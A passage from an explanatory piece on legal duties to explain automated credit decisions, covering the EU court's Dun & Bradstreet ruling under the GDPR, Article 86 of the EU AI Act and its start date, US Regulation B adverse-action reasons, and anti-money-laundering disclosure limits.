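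A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out what the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

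This is a duty to explain the score. A statement of how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual about the model and has the limits of any such counterfactual. The statement also may not explain the refusal, because *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the Austrian customer's credit score was good. Other parts of the GDPR let people obtain the data itself and have errors in it corrected.

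The duty to explain the logic applies to decisions a company makes solely by automated means. In an earlier case, the court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. If an analyst really weighs the evidence, as in the invented example, the customer may have no right to this explanation.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a person takes part, if they rely on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect someone. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The system's role concerns the score, while the main elements could include facts such as a reported payee, but the article does not expressly require the organisation to produce its evidence. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the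 holder of the invented account probably could not rely on Article 86.

It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only some duties and systems, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal as delaying Chapter III, the part of the Act on high-risk systems. For systems such as credit scoring, the proposed delay would have ended by 2 December 2027 at the latest, and lawmakers later made that a fixed date.

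Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III. A court may have to decide whether a rejected borrower already has a right under Article 86, because the lender can argue that the Act does not yet classify its system as high-risk.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you did not reach the required score" is not a sufficient reason. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

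The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose which group to compare an applicant with. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the same refusal, and the applicant may never learn which one the lender used. Both kinds of reasons explain the decision, so "too many recent late payments" can be an accurate reason even if the credit file is wrong. The applicant has to dispute the file separately.

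The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 stating that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects, so lenders should check whether guidance is still in effect before relying on it. Withdrawing guidance does not change the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

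Money laundering laws can prevent a bank from telling a customer everything it knows. In Britain, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal that someone has reported a suspicion to the authorities and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction. These rules do not require the bank to give reasons for the score or for the facts.

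They protect the report and the investigation, not every fact in the file. US regulations expressly exempt the underlying transactions and documents from the ban, provided that disclosing them does not reveal the report. The invented bank should therefore keep any mention of a report in a restricted part of the record. It could then still ask the customer who sent the 9,000 pounds, and correct the amount if the customer shows it is wrong.
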